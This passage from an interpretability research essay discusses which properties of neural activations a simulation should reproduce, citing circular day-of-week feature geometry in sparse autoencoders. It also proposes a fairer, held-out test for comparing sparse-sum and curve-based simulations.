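Researchers also have to decide which properties of real activations a simulation should reproduce. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that the feature vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle in the correct order. It argues that the superposition hypothesis doesn't cover such facts because it concerns only the sparse code. A simulation with random feature vectors would therefore miss this order even if the hypothesis were true. Researchers could instead copy the vectors from an SAE's decoder,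 but the essay argues that a decoder matrix explains the activations no better than the model's own weights, which would also reproduce them.

A flexible simulation creates a similar problem. With enough control over the strengths, angles and combinations of features, researchers could probably make a simulation built from either sparse sums or curves match any one measurement. For a fairer comparison, they could give both simulations a similar number of adjustable settings and fit them to the same properties, such as the lengths of activations and how well they cluster. They could then keep those settings fixed and test which simulation better predicts a property not used in the fitting, such as the size of the plateaus.
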